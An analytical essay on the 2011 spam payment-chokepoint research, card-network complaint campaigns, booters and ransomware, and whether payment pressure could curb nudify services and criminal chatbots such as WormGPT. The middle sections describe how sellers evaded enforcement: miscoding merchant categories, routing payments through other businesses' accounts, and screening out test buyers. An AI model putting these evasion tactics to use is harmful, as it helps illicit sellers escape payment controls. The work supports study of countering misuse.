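# The spam value chain and payment chokepoints as a model for countering AI misuse

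## How spam made money, and what the 2011 study measured

A payment intervention is an attempt to stop a harmful business by cutting off its access to payment services. Much of the evidence for the idea comes from research on email spam. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, May 2011) traced spam from the advertised link to the bank that took the customer's money. It found that three banks handled payment for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

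The 15 authors treated spam as a value chain, meaning all the steps and suppliers needed to turn an advertisement into money. They looked for a chokepoint, which is a step with so few suppliers, each slow or costly to replace, that losing one stops the business. Similar reasoning now appears in discussions of commercial AI misuse, which is harmful use of AI that someone sells as a product or service, or carries out for profit. One example is a nudify service, a website or app that uses AI to make sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs. Whether the reasoning applies to AI misuse depends on why banks were hard to replace in the spam trade, and on how well the 2011 measurements support the claim that they were.

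### The business behind a spam message

Around 2000 a single spammer might have sent the mail, built the shop, taken the payment and shipped the goods. By 2010 most spammers were advertisers who worked for an affiliate programme, a business that runs the shop, takes payment and pays independent advertisers a commission on each sale, typically 30–50%. Samosseiko's *The partnerka*, a 2009 paper from the security company Sophos, described hundreds of such networks and thousands of affiliates sending them visitors. Stefan Savage, who co-wrote the spam study, called the arrangement "outsourced advertising" in *Interview with Stefan Savage* (;login:, 2011). The spammer could in turn rent a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to send the mail.

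The affiliate programme supplied page templates, a shopping cart, sales tracking and customer service, and it contracted with payment firms and suppliers of the goods. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, locates the handover from affiliate to programme at the "checkout" button. A customer who clicked it left the affiliate's advertising and entered a billing system that the programme controlled. Hundreds of spammers could therefore depend on one programme's bank.

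One order from the 2011 study illustrates the whole chain. On 27 October 2010 the Grum botnet delivered an email advertising Viagra. It linked to a domain registered nine days earlier through a Russian registrar, a company that sells domain names. A machine in China translated the name into a network address, and a machine in Brazil served the shop, "Pharmacy Express", a brand of the Russian affiliate programme Mailien. At checkout the browser moved to a payment page on a server in Turkey. The customer's bank then paid Azerigazbank, in Baku, Azerbaijan. Ten days later the tablets arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

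### How a card payment reaches the seller

A Visa or Mastercard purchase involves a customer, a seller and three intermediaries. The issuing bank gave the customer the card, the acquiring bank accepts card payments on behalf of the seller, and the card network connects the two banks and sets the rules. The seller sends the card details and the price to its acquiring bank, which asks the issuing bank, through the network, to authorise the payment. That request includes the acquiring bank's identification number and country, and a merchant category code, a four-digit label for the seller's line of business (5912 stands for drug stores and pharmacies). If the issuing bank approves, it sets the money aside. The money moves later, often after about a day, in a step called settlement. An American issuing bank can therefore see which foreign bank is processing a payment for the seller, and can refuse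 the payment before any money moves.

To take cards, a seller needs a merchant account with an acquiring bank. Customers can dispute a charge months after the sale, and if the seller has vanished or cannot pay, the bank has to cover the refund. *Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook from the OCC, a US bank regulator, puts the period of exposure at up to 180 days. Because of this risk, many banks refuse online pharmacies and other "high-risk" sellers. Those that accept them charge high fees. McCoy and colleagues report fees of 10% of sales or more at a processor that caters to such sellers, compared with under 2% for a low-risk shop. The bank or processor will usually also hold back part of the seller's revenue to cover refunds and fines. This holdback was commonly 10% of revenue, kept for 90 to 180 days, and a seller accused of a crime could lose all of it.

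Ordinary merchants can change processors "virtually overnight", according to the OCC, because acquirers compete hard for their business. Replacing a bank is difficult for sellers who are considered high-risk or have already lost an account. American acquirers check applicants against MATCH, a shared list of merchants whose accounts other banks closed for reasons such as fraud or excessive disputes. A seller that passes for an ordinary business avoids most of these difficulties.

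### From a billion links to 76 card records

The researchers collected spam from 1 August to 31 October 2010. They got 968,918,303 web addresses from seven outside feeds and from copies of spam-sending malware that they ran under their own control. Most of the addresses were duplicates or led to the same few domains. The team's software visited nearly 15 million of them and loaded over 6 million pages, which covered the domains behind 98% of all the addresses received. It then grouped pages with similar code. The researchers used keywords to identify shops selling pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software, and hand-written rules to assign the shops to affiliate programmes. Savage told ;login: that he checked the results by looking at several tens of thousands of pages himself.

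This left 45 programmes: 30 for pharmaceuticals, 10 for replicas and 5 for software. Together they used 69,002 domains and accounted for 38% of the addresses in the feeds. The team left out pornography and gambling, which were also common in spam, for institutional reasons.

The researchers had to make undercover test purchases to find out which bank handled a shop's payments, because crawling websites couldn't reveal it. Getting the university's permission took at least a year. Finding a suitable card was nearly as hard, because statements for most prepaid cards omit the number that identifies the acquiring bank, and the merchant name they print is, in Savage's experience, routinely false. Eventually a specialist issuer agreed to create a new Visa card for each order and provide the full transaction records.

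Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 received authorisation and 56 settled. All but seven of the settled orders arrived. Authorisation was enough to identify the bank, so even authorised orders that didn't settle provided data. Nearly half of the failures came from one programme, ZedCash, whose operators had probably become suspicious of so many orders. On legal advice, the team bought only non-prescription products from the pharmacies, and only software it already had a licence for. No programme received more than $277.

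A reader commenting on *Spam as a Business* (2011), a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, complained that 76 orders was a small number. Chris Kanich, one of the study's authors, replied that the team had chosen the orders to reach as many different programmes as possible, not as a random sample. That is a fair defence if each programme had one set of banking arrangements. The orders suggest that each did, since purchases from different sites of the same programme cleared through the same bank with only two exceptions. The use of Visa for every order is a harder limitation to answer, because it left the study with no direct evidence of which banks took the same shops' Mastercard payments.

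The card records showed 13 acquiring banks according to the paper's text, or 14 according to its table. They also showed that most sellers reported their trade accurately to the card networks. All the software orders carried the code for software stores, and 85% of the pharmacy orders carried the code for pharmacies. ZedCash concealed its trade under a general code for direct marketing. Levchenko and colleagues suggest that the other sellers used accurate codes because Visa fined banks with miscoded accounts.

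### Concentration and switching cost

The 2011 study compared the links of the chain by estimating how much spam would lose its route to a sale if a given supplier stopped serving these shops. The researchers weighted each domain by the volume of spam that advertised it, leaving out the botnet feeds, which would have skewed the result. They had not placed an order through each of the 69,002 domains, so they assumed that every domain in a programme used the bank they had identified through test purchases from that programme.

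| Link in the chain | Largest supplier's share | Alternatives | Cost and time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | NauNet (Russia), almost 40% | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 a domain in bulk; hours |
| Web hosting | Evolva (Romania), just over 10% | Thousands of providers and millions of hijacked machines | From about $30 a month; on demand |
| Acquiring bank | Azerigazbank (Azerbaijan), over 60% | Thousands of banks, few willing to take high-risk sellers | Set-up fees and holdbacks; five days at the very least |

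The goods themselves came from 13 suppliers, and the authors saw no clear bottleneck there.

"Over 95%" is the share of spam, within three product categories, that advertised programmes whose test orders cleared through Azerigazbank, DnB Nord in Latvia, or the St Kitts-Nevis-Anguilla National Bank in the Caribbean. It is not a share of sales or of orders placed, although the project page, ICSI's *Click Trajectories*, loosely describes Azerigazbank's share as over 60% "of our purchases". The figure also depends a good deal on a few large programmes. RX-Promotion, Mailien and GlavMed accounted for nearly 59% of the weighted spam, and all three used Azerigazbank. If one of them had banked elsewhere, payment processing would have looked noticeably less concentrated.

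Registrars were concentrated too, so concentration alone could not settle where to intervene. "Click Trajectories" weighed each intervention's effect on the spammer's business against the effort it takes. The paper defined that effect as the cost of replacing the lost resource plus the revenue lost in the meantime. It could not put exact figures on either, but argued that the differences between the links in the chain were large enough to make precision unnecessary.

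Suppose a programme takes $20,000 a day by card. When a registrar suspends one of its domains, the programme buys another for a dollar and loses a few hours of traffic from one batch of email. In Scientific American's *Secret to Stopping Spam*, Savage likewise says that replacement domains are cheap, thousands of registrars sell them, and the spammer barely notices. But if the programme loses its only merchant account, five days without card sales cost it $100,000, and a holdback of 10% over 90 to 180 days puts another $180,000 to $360,000 at risk. McCoy and colleagues similarly say that a merchant whose bank drops it may forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars in holdback and spend weeks finding a suitable replacement.

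The five-day figure comes from the researchers' search for processors that would open an account for such a business. The quickest were third-party firms that put their own name in front of the seller's, and one of them advertised ready-made shell companies. Opening an account directly with a bank took days or weeks and required checks by the bank, the card network and a processor.

Yet the fact that spammers used only a few banks does not prove that others were unavailable. Paul Crowley, commenting under Schneier's post, pointed out that spammers would use the banks that suited them best, and that nobody could know how much worse the next bank was until someone closed off the first. Savage replied that the number of banks mattered less than the value of the relationship. He said banks were "not infinitely expensive" to replace, and spammers did change them from time to time, but replacing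 them cost far more than replacing domains or botnets.

The study's evidence on this is mixed. The team kept placing orders for four months after the main measurement, and many programmes stayed with the same bank. Most of those that moved went to another bank already on the list, which supports the view that few banks would take them. But RX-Promotion, GlavMed and Mailien, the three largest customers of the most important bank in the study, all appear to have left that bank, Azerigazbank, for another Azerbaijani bank, Bank Standard, on or around 25 January 2011. The orders didn't show how long the switch took or what it cost. When an order from another programme, DrugRevenue, failed, it was immediately retried at two other banks. A seller with accounts in reserve can therefore avoid losing five days of sales, though it can still lose its holdback.

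### The proposal to US issuing banks

Levchenko and colleagues saw two ways to use the chokepoint. One was to press the acquiring banks to drop the merchants. They expected this to be slow, and probably to take longer than a merchant would need to find a new bank. Selling the goods was not clearly illegal where the banks were, and many people in those countries sympathised with the spammers' complaint that Western governments were only protecting Western companies. Pressure worked faster in at least one case. By 25 May 2011, within a week of the first press reports on the study, DnB Nord's parent company had confirmed that it no longer worked with the customer concerned, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011).

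"Click Trajectories" favoured blocking payments at the customer's bank. US issuing banks would refuse purchases made without the physical card if they fell under the category codes that spam shops used and went through an acquiring bank on a list. A modest number of test purchases would keep the list current. When a programme began using a new bank, the next test purchase would reveal it, and issuing banks could add that bank long before the programme could find another. Savage thought issuers were also better placed to act than Visa or Mastercard, which could not enforce American law on foreign banks, because issuers operated in the country where the sales were illegal.

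A blacklist of this kind would have side effects. One of Schneier's readers objected that going after a bank means going after all its customers. The category codes narrow the target, but an honest pharmacy that banked at Azerigazbank would still have lost its American online trade. The codes also worked as a filter only while sellers reported them truthfully, and a blacklist would have given sellers a new reason to lie.

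Online gambling provided a precedent. Under a 2006 statute, US payment firms must have procedures to block payments for unlawful internet gambling, and the eCFR's *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling (Regulation GG)* (2008) sets out what counts as adequate. A card network can comply by requiring category codes with each authorisation request, making sure that it or the issuing bank can refuse suspect requests, and checking that merchants use the right codes. The rule also protects a firm from liability for refusing a payment it reasonably believes to be unlawful.

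That precedent rests on a legal duty, and banks that carry it out are protected. For spam, the researchers could point to a legal basis for refusing payments for regulated drugs, replicas and pirated software, but herbal products were a harder case because they were largely unregulated. They conceded that the political challenges would be significant. Part of the difficulty was that spam was very profitable for the banks and card companies that moved the payments, as Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure observed in Dark Reading's *3 Banks Service Majority Of Spam-Driven Sales*. Savage said the team could not yet tell whether issuing banks had the right incentives to act.

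No one had tried it on spam either. The 2011 study measured who supplied whom and inferred what would happen if a supplier withdrew, without closing any accounts or blocking any payments. The researchers did not expect payment pressure to end spam, since some spam sells nothing by card, and Savage described the aim as reducing the problem to an acceptable level at the lowest cost. McCoy and colleagues later wrote that in 2011 they had lacked the data to evaluate the theory, and that few concerted efforts of this kind were under way. The data became available soon after 2011, when brand owners and card networks began closing merchants' accounts.

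## What happened when card networks closed spam merchants' accounts

The card networks acted against spam merchants through the acquiring banks. This usually took less than a month, although Levchenko and colleagues had expected it to be slow. The networks' contracts with their member banks forbid sales of goods that are illegal in the country where they are sold, and Visa and Mastercard can fine a bank that breaks this rule. A brand owner with a sound complaint therefore didn't need a judge or the police.

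### From test purchase to closed account

To make a complaint, a drug or software company ordered its own product from a suspect site and sent the payment record to the card network. The network traced the payment to the acquiring bank and told the bank to fix the problem or face a fine. According to Krebs on Security (2012), a news site about computer crime, the bank then investigated and could contest the complaint. If it didn't contest it, the bank had to either prevent further sales of that kind, which in practice meant closing the merchant account, or pay fines that rose with each violation. A bank that still didn't comply could eventually lose the right to open merchant accounts.

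Complaints had recently become easier to make and riskier for banks. In 2010 brand owners, payment firms and the White House's intellectual property coordinator agreed on a quicker way to handle them. In September 2011 the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, a non-profit whose members included many brand owners, announced a portal for reporting sites. New Visa rules that took effect in June 2011 classed pharmacies as high-risk and named unlawful sales of prescription drugs and sales of counterfeits as examples of illegal transactions. A bank now needed $100 million in equity capital to sign up new high-risk online merchants. From December 2011 intermediaries handling such merchants had to register.

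Visa also raised its fines. In a forum post quoted by Krebs on Security, the manager of one pharmacy programme wrote that from November 2011 Visa charged $25,000 for every domain selling brands such as Viagra or Cialis. The manager said that all the sizeable programmes had since paid hundreds of thousands of dollars and that some banks had stopped handling pharmacy business completely. The manager was an interested party, but was writing for affiliates and had little reason to exaggerate the trouble to them.

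### What the test orders showed

McCoy and colleagues could treat the campaign as a natural experiment, a comparison made possible by events outside the researchers' control. They had extended the 2011 purchases to 40 affiliate programmes over more than two years, with 25 programmes selling pharmaceuticals and 15 selling counterfeit software. They attempted 676 orders, and the 429 that succeeded went through 30 acquiring banks. Brand owners and financial firms also told them the dates and targets of about 170 complaints, which began in November 2011 and targeted more than 25 programmes. The researchers could therefore see whether an account stopped taking orders after a complaint, and where the seller's payments went next.

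In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days. One of the slower cases was PharmCash, a modest-sized pharmacy programme with one account at the State Bank of Mauritius and another at TBC Bank in Georgia. Complaints about both accounts arrived in mid-November 2011, and the accounts were out of use within two months. PharmCash then opened a new account at each of the same banks. After a second round of complaints, it lost those too and moved to two Chinese banks.

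For every account that had stopped taking orders, the researchers then recorded what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same programme.

| Next order | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) | All, no complaint (185) | All, complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% | 36% | 10% |
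| Went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% | 45% | 69% |
| No successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% | 18% | 21% |

Complaints drove sellers away from their banks. The share of sellers with no successful purchase rose from 18% to 21%, which is too small a change to mean much, so across both trades sellers usually moved rather than closed. In 13 of the 48 cases, the seller switched to an account it already had at another bank. DrugRevenue, for instance, took payments through four banks between July 2011 and January 2012.

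The combined figures cover two trades with different results. For software, the share of accounts with no successful purchase was 18% without a complaint and 38% after one. For pharmacies, it was 18% without a complaint and 13% after one. The samples are small, and the 38% represents six accounts out of 16. If complaints had made no difference, chance would still produce a software share at least that high about one time in nine. The accounts were also not fully independent, because some programmes shared a payment provider.

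The two groups also differ in timing, since all the complaints date from after Visa's rule change, while the other accounts are spread over the whole period. In these data, a seller that recognised a test buyer and refused the order also looks like a seller that had lost its bank. However, the researchers knew of only some of the complaints, so a few of the 185 accounts may have received one as well, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

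### Why software sellers fared worse

Better evidence on software comes from the sellers. At first, four banks handled payments for 13 programmes selling pirated software. In November 2011 a large software company began complaining about all the programmes, and about each new account as they opened it. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a 2015 survey of research on the criminal economy by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, identifies the company as Microsoft. The programmes spread across eleven new banks. One programme, OEMPay, told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," wrote a member of a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later, forum members heard that every programme had closed.

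That was an exaggeration, since some test orders still went through in 2012. One of the original four banks, Latvijas Krajbanka, was also hit by an unrelated banking crisis around the same time. But Savage likewise told Krebs on Security that the campaign "all but shut down the entire OEM ecosystem".

Pursuing every seller mattered for two reasons. First, banks and processors accept high-risk merchants because the fees make up for the expected trouble, but if every new account for pirated software attracts a complaint within weeks, even a specialist in risky clients has no reason to open one. Second, affiliates leave a programme that can't process payments reliably, and the top tenth of them bring in 75–85% of its revenue, as Savage noted in a comment under the Krebs article. When a single pharmacy programme lost its bank, its best affiliates could take their customers to a competitor, whereas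 software affiliates had almost no other programme to join. McCoy and colleagues add that the complaints against pharmacies were less comprehensive, and that the pharmacy trade was larger, more sophisticated and more profitable.

A test purchase of a few tens of dollars could lead to an account closure that cost the seller far more, even if it found a new bank. For example, if a programme had card sales of $1 million a month and its bank held back 10% for 180 days, the bank would be holding about $600,000 at any time. The programme could lose all of it when the account closed. Savage put a pharmacy programme's net revenue at 10–20% of gross, or $100,000 to $200,000 a month in this example, so one closure could wipe out three to six months of profit, before counting fines and lost sales. Real losses could be larger, as the forfeited holdback exceeded $1 million in many cases, according to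 McCoy and colleagues.

Action against other links in the chain rarely did as much damage. Thomas and colleagues divide the criminal economy into profit centres, which bring in money from victims or customers, and support centres, such as botnets and sellers of fake accounts, which depend on that money. Support centres recovered quickly. The MegaD botnet was running again within a month of its takedown. Twitter disabled several million fake accounts before merchants could sell them, but the merchants had new ones on sale within two weeks. In 2008 internet providers cut off McColo, which hosted control servers for several large botnets. Spam fell by more than 35%, but over the next five months the spammers moved their servers elsewhere.

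### How sellers got around complaints

Because a complaint needed a successful test purchase, many sellers tried to block test buyers. Over two years, fourteen pharmacy programmes held orders until they had confirmed them by phone. Others asked for a scan of the customer's driving licence, bank card or prescription. Some rejected cards from banks that investigators were known to use, and a few sold only to existing customers. 4RX stopped offering Visa to visitors with American internet addresses but still offered it to Europeans.

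These checks made investigations slower and more expensive, and they also drove away real customers. After the RxPayouts programme began requiring photo identification in January 2012, one affiliate complained that sales to new customers had fallen to zero, and another said only about 10% of orders were going through.

A simpler method was to stop selling the complaining company's products. Only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse, so two programmes selling pirated software removed that company's titles, kept selling other firms' titles and continued using the same banks. Those other firms could have complained too, but nobody had organised this. Pharmacies similarly offered "sildenafil citrate" in place of Viagra, which avoided the trademark, though American customers might not know what sildenafil was.

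Pharmacies, which had mostly used accurate category codes in 2010, also began to disguise their sales as cosmetics or groceries. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes as high-risk, the share of miscoded transactions rose to almost 50% over the last eight months of the study and close to 70% in the last two. By mid-2012, the blacklist proposed for American issuing banks would therefore have missed most of the pharmacy sales it was meant to stop.

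Some sellers disguised their payments by running them through another business's merchant account. ZedCash and another pharmacy programme used the account of an online wallet company, and a software seller used that of a car rental agency in Spain. This broke the card networks' rules whatever the goods were, so a bank could close the account as soon as it found out, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

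Sellers who could no longer take cards tried Western Union, electronic cheques, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin. McCoy and colleagues report that, by all accounts, software sellers' attempts to keep selling through PayPal or Bitcoin failed. Savage said this was because American consumers, who made up most of the demand, would not use unfamiliar payment methods for an ordinary purchase. He said that sales fell by an order of magnitude when programmes lost Visa and switched to substitutes. He expected exceptions where buyers were desperate or determined, and named ransomware, oxycodone and online gambling.

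### PayPal and the sellers of denial-of-service attacks

A later campaign tested the idea on more determined buyers, the customers of "booters". A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. Subscriptions typically cost $10 to $300 a month, and most booters took payment through PayPal. Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, followed the PayPal accounts of 23 booters for about six weeks in 2014, then reported them to PayPal, which froze the accounts and the money in them.

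The average life of a booter's PayPal account fell from about eight days to about three. Before the campaign, 70–80% of the booters could accept PayPal on a given day; afterwards, mostly between 10% and 30% could. Seven of the 23 booters closed, and most of the rest turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin. One stayed open by using 22 PayPal accounts for less than two days each. The pressure lasted only while someone kept looking for accounts, and other booters made them harder to find with an automated crawler by disguising the link between their site and PayPal or by making customers open a support ticket before paying.

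Booters had little chance of replacing PayPal with a bank. Karami and colleagues put the upfront cost of a dedicated card account at about $25,000 to $50,000, including fees and potential fines. A pharmacy programme with millions in monthly sales could afford that, but the two established booters whose income they examined earned only about $2,000 and $25,000 a month. Bitcoin cost less but brought in fewer customers. At Lizard Stresser, which accepted only Bitcoin, under 2% of registered users bought a subscription, compared with 15% and 23% at two booters that took PayPal at least some of the time. Press coverage may have lowered Lizard Stresser's rate by attracting people who registered out of curiosity, but 42 of its 225 support tickets came from people asking to pay by PayPal.

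The clearest revenue data come from vDOS, a large booter whose database leaked. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy) calculates that vDOS earned over $597,000 in two years. Krebs on Security (2017) quotes the researchers' figures for the period when PayPal began closing vDOS's accounts. By August 2015, monthly PayPal income had fallen by $12,458, or 44%, while Bitcoin income had risen by $6,360, replacing about half the loss. Total revenue fell from a peak of over $42,000 a month to just over $20,000 in the last full month. Attacks fell by about 40%, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000, although the attack data are incomplete. A companion study, *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017), found that customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

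An anonymous commenter under the Krebs article objected that the owners may have ended up no worse off, because PayPal's seizures had long left them with less than half of their income. If so, the fall in revenue overstates the fall in profit, but the finding that vDOS lost paying customers and launched fewer attacks would still hold. However, the evidence comes from a single service, with no similar booter outside PayPal's campaign for comparison.

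PayPal had less success against eWhoring, a fraud in which sellers pose as someone else online using that person's sexual images. *Understanding eWhoring* (2019) found that account closures had pushed some sellers to Amazon gift cards, which they believed were less closely policed. But PayPal remained one of the most popular ways to pay, and sellers regularly swapped advice on using it.

### Fake antivirus and ransomware

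Fake antivirus software warned people that their computers were infected and charged them $60–80, usually by card, for a useless fix. It brought in more than $130 million between 2008 and 2010. According to Thomas and colleagues, the main programmes stopped abruptly in 2011, when police, banks and researchers froze their payments and dismantled the botnet that spread the software.

It is impossible to say how much of the decline in fake antivirus scams was due to the disruption of card payments. eWeek's *Fake Antivirus Declines After June Raids Shut Down Credit Card Payments* reports that in June 2011 police in several countries seized over 40 computers and took control of five bank accounts. A day later, Russian authorities arrested the head of ChronoPay, a company that had processed card payments for many of these scams.

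Ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands money for the key, took over in 2012 and 2013. CryptoLocker, the best-known early example, demanded $100 to $400 in Bitcoin or prepaid vouchers. About 1.3% of its roughly 500,000 victims paid, for an estimated $3 million. The timing is consistent with criminals moving to a business that didn't need banks, but it doesn't show that the loss of card payments caused the move. Ransomware does show that Bitcoin's failure among spam merchants had much to do with their customers. Someone who wanted cheap pills could go to another shop, but a CryptoLocker victim without a backup could get the key from only one seller, and so had a strong reason to learn how to buy Bitcoin.

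Governments could still put pressure on cryptocurrency exchanges, because most people need one to turn ordinary money into Bitcoin and back. By 2015 governments were requiring exchanges to check customers' identities and report large transfers. Centralised digital currencies were easier to shut down. The United States seized the assets of Liberty Reserve, a Costa Rican company through which criminals had allegedly laundered $6 billion. Thomas and colleagues note that its users lost the money they had there but could move to other payment services.

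## How commercial AI misuse is paid for, and who applies the spam study to it

Researchers who study commercial AI misuse often recommend acting against payment services, but few build on the spam research. Of four recent studies that measure or map these markets, two cite Levchenko and colleagues, and only one does so for the idea of a payment chokepoint.

### Who cites the spam study, and for what

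Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) borrow the spam study's idea of looking for a chokepoint in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, an audit of 20 nudify websites. They credit Levchenko and colleagues with showing that the search starts with finding out which businesses could apply pressure, and they name payment processors as one candidate.

They describe the spam study inaccurately, however. Their reference list instead cites *Spamalytics*, an earlier paper on how often spam leads to a sale. They also write that the researchers found three banks handling all of one spam network's profits, and so brought the network to a halt. In fact, the three banks served many competing programmes, the researchers closed no accounts, and most pharmacies that later lost an account after a complaint moved to another bank. Anyone relying on their description would expect too much from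 a payment intervention against nudify sites.

The preprint, *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, November 2024), doesn't mention the spam study, but it already recommends "demonetization" and points to research on stalkerware, software for secretly monitoring someone's phone. The team seems to have got the idea of payment pressure from the stalkerware research and added the spam precedent later.

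Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) cite the spam study in *Malla*, their study of criminal chatbots, as one of five precedents for buying illicit services to research them. They suggest that the companies hosting the chatbots' cryptocurrency shops should help disrupt the trade, but they don't connect this to the spam research.

The other two studies reason in a similar way without citing the spam study. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, recommend that websites hosting image models investigate payment channels that coordinated sellers share. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, map 11 categories of technology behind AI-generated sexual images of people who didn't consent, and sort them by role: creation, distribution, discovery, infrastructure and monetisation. Payment processors are the only category under monetisation.

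The map resembles a value chain, but it doesn't estimate how concentrated each category is or what a replacement would cost, so it can't show where pressure would do the most damage. Ding and colleagues also used it to sort 63 US state laws. Only five explicitly cover technology companies, and none of those five appears to cover payment processors. American banks that block gambling payments are legally required to do so, but these laws don't create a similar duty for AI abuse.

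The most direct use of the spam study is in a paper on platform abuse rather than AI misuse. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026), written by two employees of the ride-hailing company Grab, cites the study as evidence that criminals can add fake accounts more easily than they can add ways of collecting money. The paper generalises this into a claim about organised fraud, the "Fraudster's Trilemma".

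### Who pays, and how

The effect of payment pressure depends on who pays, how they pay, and how easily the recipient can switch to another method. All three vary a good deal across types of AI misuse.

| Kind of misuse | Who pays | Main payment methods | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify services | The user | Cryptocurrency, PayPal, cards, app stores | Most sites already take cryptocurrency, but may lose customers without the rest |
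| Criminal chatbots | The user | Cryptocurrency | Easy, and free substitutes exist |
| AI-assisted fraud | The victim | Whatever the fraudster can collect and cash out | Depends on the supply of accounts to receive the money |
| Downloadable models | Often nobody | Patreon, Ko-fi, PayPal and Alipay for extras | Existing files need no further payment |

### Nudify services

Gibson and colleagues collected site names from campaign groups and from online lists of "top" nudify apps until no new ones appeared. They found 24 sites, of which 20 were still running in July 2024. They visited the sites from the United States and recorded prices, features and payment options. They uploaded no photographs and bought nothing, so their results describe only what the sites advertised.

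All 20 sites charged money. At the 19 automated sites, an image on the cheapest paid plan cost $0.31 on average, ranging from $0.06 to $1.00. The remaining site charged $20 for a person to make the image with AI tools. Eight sites offered a free undressed image but blurred or watermarked it to get the user to pay. Like the spam shops, these businesses need many small payments from ordinary consumers.

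Seventeen sites accepted cryptocurrency (the paper's discussion gives 16), eight accepted PayPal and seven accepted credit cards. A few took Apple's wallet or Patreon, a membership platform, and one took "skins", tradable items from video games. Five sites accepted only cryptocurrency, and the other 15 accepted at least one method besides cryptocurrency.

Four sites gave customers a 10–20% discount for paying in cryptocurrency. A seller has little reason to give up that much revenue if customers would choose cryptocurrency anyway, and the discount is about as large as the fees that high-risk spam merchants paid for card processing. This suggests that cards and PayPal still bring in customers but are expensive or unreliable for the seller. The study can't confirm this because it has no figures on how much money came through each payment method.

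The nudify sites that took cryptocurrency used payment gateways, companies that make such payments easier for the customer. A gateway could refuse to serve these sites, much as a card processor could. The study did not measure how many gateways the sites used or how quickly a site could replace one.

None of the four AI studies repeated the 2011 spam study's method of tracing acquiring banks. Gibson and colleagues read the payment options off the websites, Lin and colleagues followed cryptocurrency addresses, Wang and colleagues collected links, and Ding and colleagues worked from published sources. Their evidence can't show whether a few banks or many handle card payments to nudify sites. A few test purchases with a card that reveals the acquiring bank would begin to answer this, though researchers would be paying an abusive business, as the spam team did.

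Eight of the 20 nudify sites had affiliate schemes, as spam programmes did. Of the six that disclosed their rates, one paid affiliates 25% of the revenue from new customers, two paid 30%, two paid 40%, and one paid 50%. Spam affiliates typically earned 30–50%. They left programmes that couldn't process payments reliably, but nobody has measured whether nudify affiliates do the same.

Resale could make closing a merchant account less effective. Five sites sold access to their model for $20 to $299 a month, and one invited buyers to resell the service. If each reseller takes its own payments, one model can serve several shops with separate merchant accounts, and closing one account leaves the other shops running. The resellers still have to pay the model's owner, so the owner's account may be a better target. Gibson and colleagues warn that a chain of resellers could also hide who the owner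 is.

Ding and colleagues value the nudify economy at over $36 million, citing Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Indicator estimated that 18 services had revenue of between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in the six months to May 2025. Doubling the upper figure gives $36.8 million, so the $36 million figure looks like the top of Indicator's range extended to a full year, which makes "over" misleading.

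Indicator's range averages roughly $24,000 to $170,000 a month per service. The average service in the sample could therefore probably afford the upfront cost of a dedicated card account, which makes it more like a spam pharmacy than a booter. However, many sites in the sample may be too small to afford one.

Revenue estimates for mobile apps are not a reliable measure of what people spend to undress women in photographs. Ding and colleagues report a January 2026 count by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, of apps that could do this or put the women in bikinis. The group found 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. It counted apps by what they could do, so the revenue may include payments for ordinary photo editing. Its October 2026 total of $3.9 billion for 135 apps is so much larger that it probably includes popular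 general-purpose apps.

Apple and Google keep part of the apps' revenue. If both companies removed an app, it would lose both its main way of reaching customers and its income from the stores. Ding and colleagues list app stores only under discovery, but for apps the stores are also a payment chokepoint, more concentrated than the banks in the spam trade.

Websites depend on other large suppliers too. Indicator's audit of 85 nudify sites found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let users sign in with Google. Hosting was much less concentrated in the spam trade. MrDeepFakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 after announcing that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently and that the site had lost data. So a supplier other than a bank can end such a business, at least when the site has no usable backup.

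Payment pressure also depends on someone reporting the seller, as brand owners did with spam. A person in a nudified photograph usually doesn't know which site made it. Gibson and colleagues suggest that regulators who receive reports of abusive images could use watermarks to identify the site. Seven of the 20 sites added watermarks, but offered to remove them for customers who bought the most expensive plan.

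### Criminal chatbots

Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, posted between November 2022 and October 2023. They found 14 chatbot services that offered to write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. Most subscriptions cost between $65 and $199 a month, while some sellers charged per message or just once.

Three of the services were sold through shops built on Sellix or BTCPay Server, both of which handle cryptocurrency. Sellix is a company and can close a seller's shop, but BTCPay Server is free software that sellers can run themselves, so no single company can withdraw it from everyone.

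The best-known service, WormGPT, received 84 cryptocurrency payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Lin and colleagues put its revenue at $28,325, but that figure appears to be wrong. They list receipts of 0.241 bitcoin and 2.41 ether, which were worth about $10,000 in total at the time. Their total adds $26,783 and $1,542, which are close to the prices of one whole bitcoin and one whole ether in autumn 2023. On either figure, a dedicated card account would have cost most or all of the revenue, so WormGPT, which had no bank that could cut it off, had little reason to look for one.

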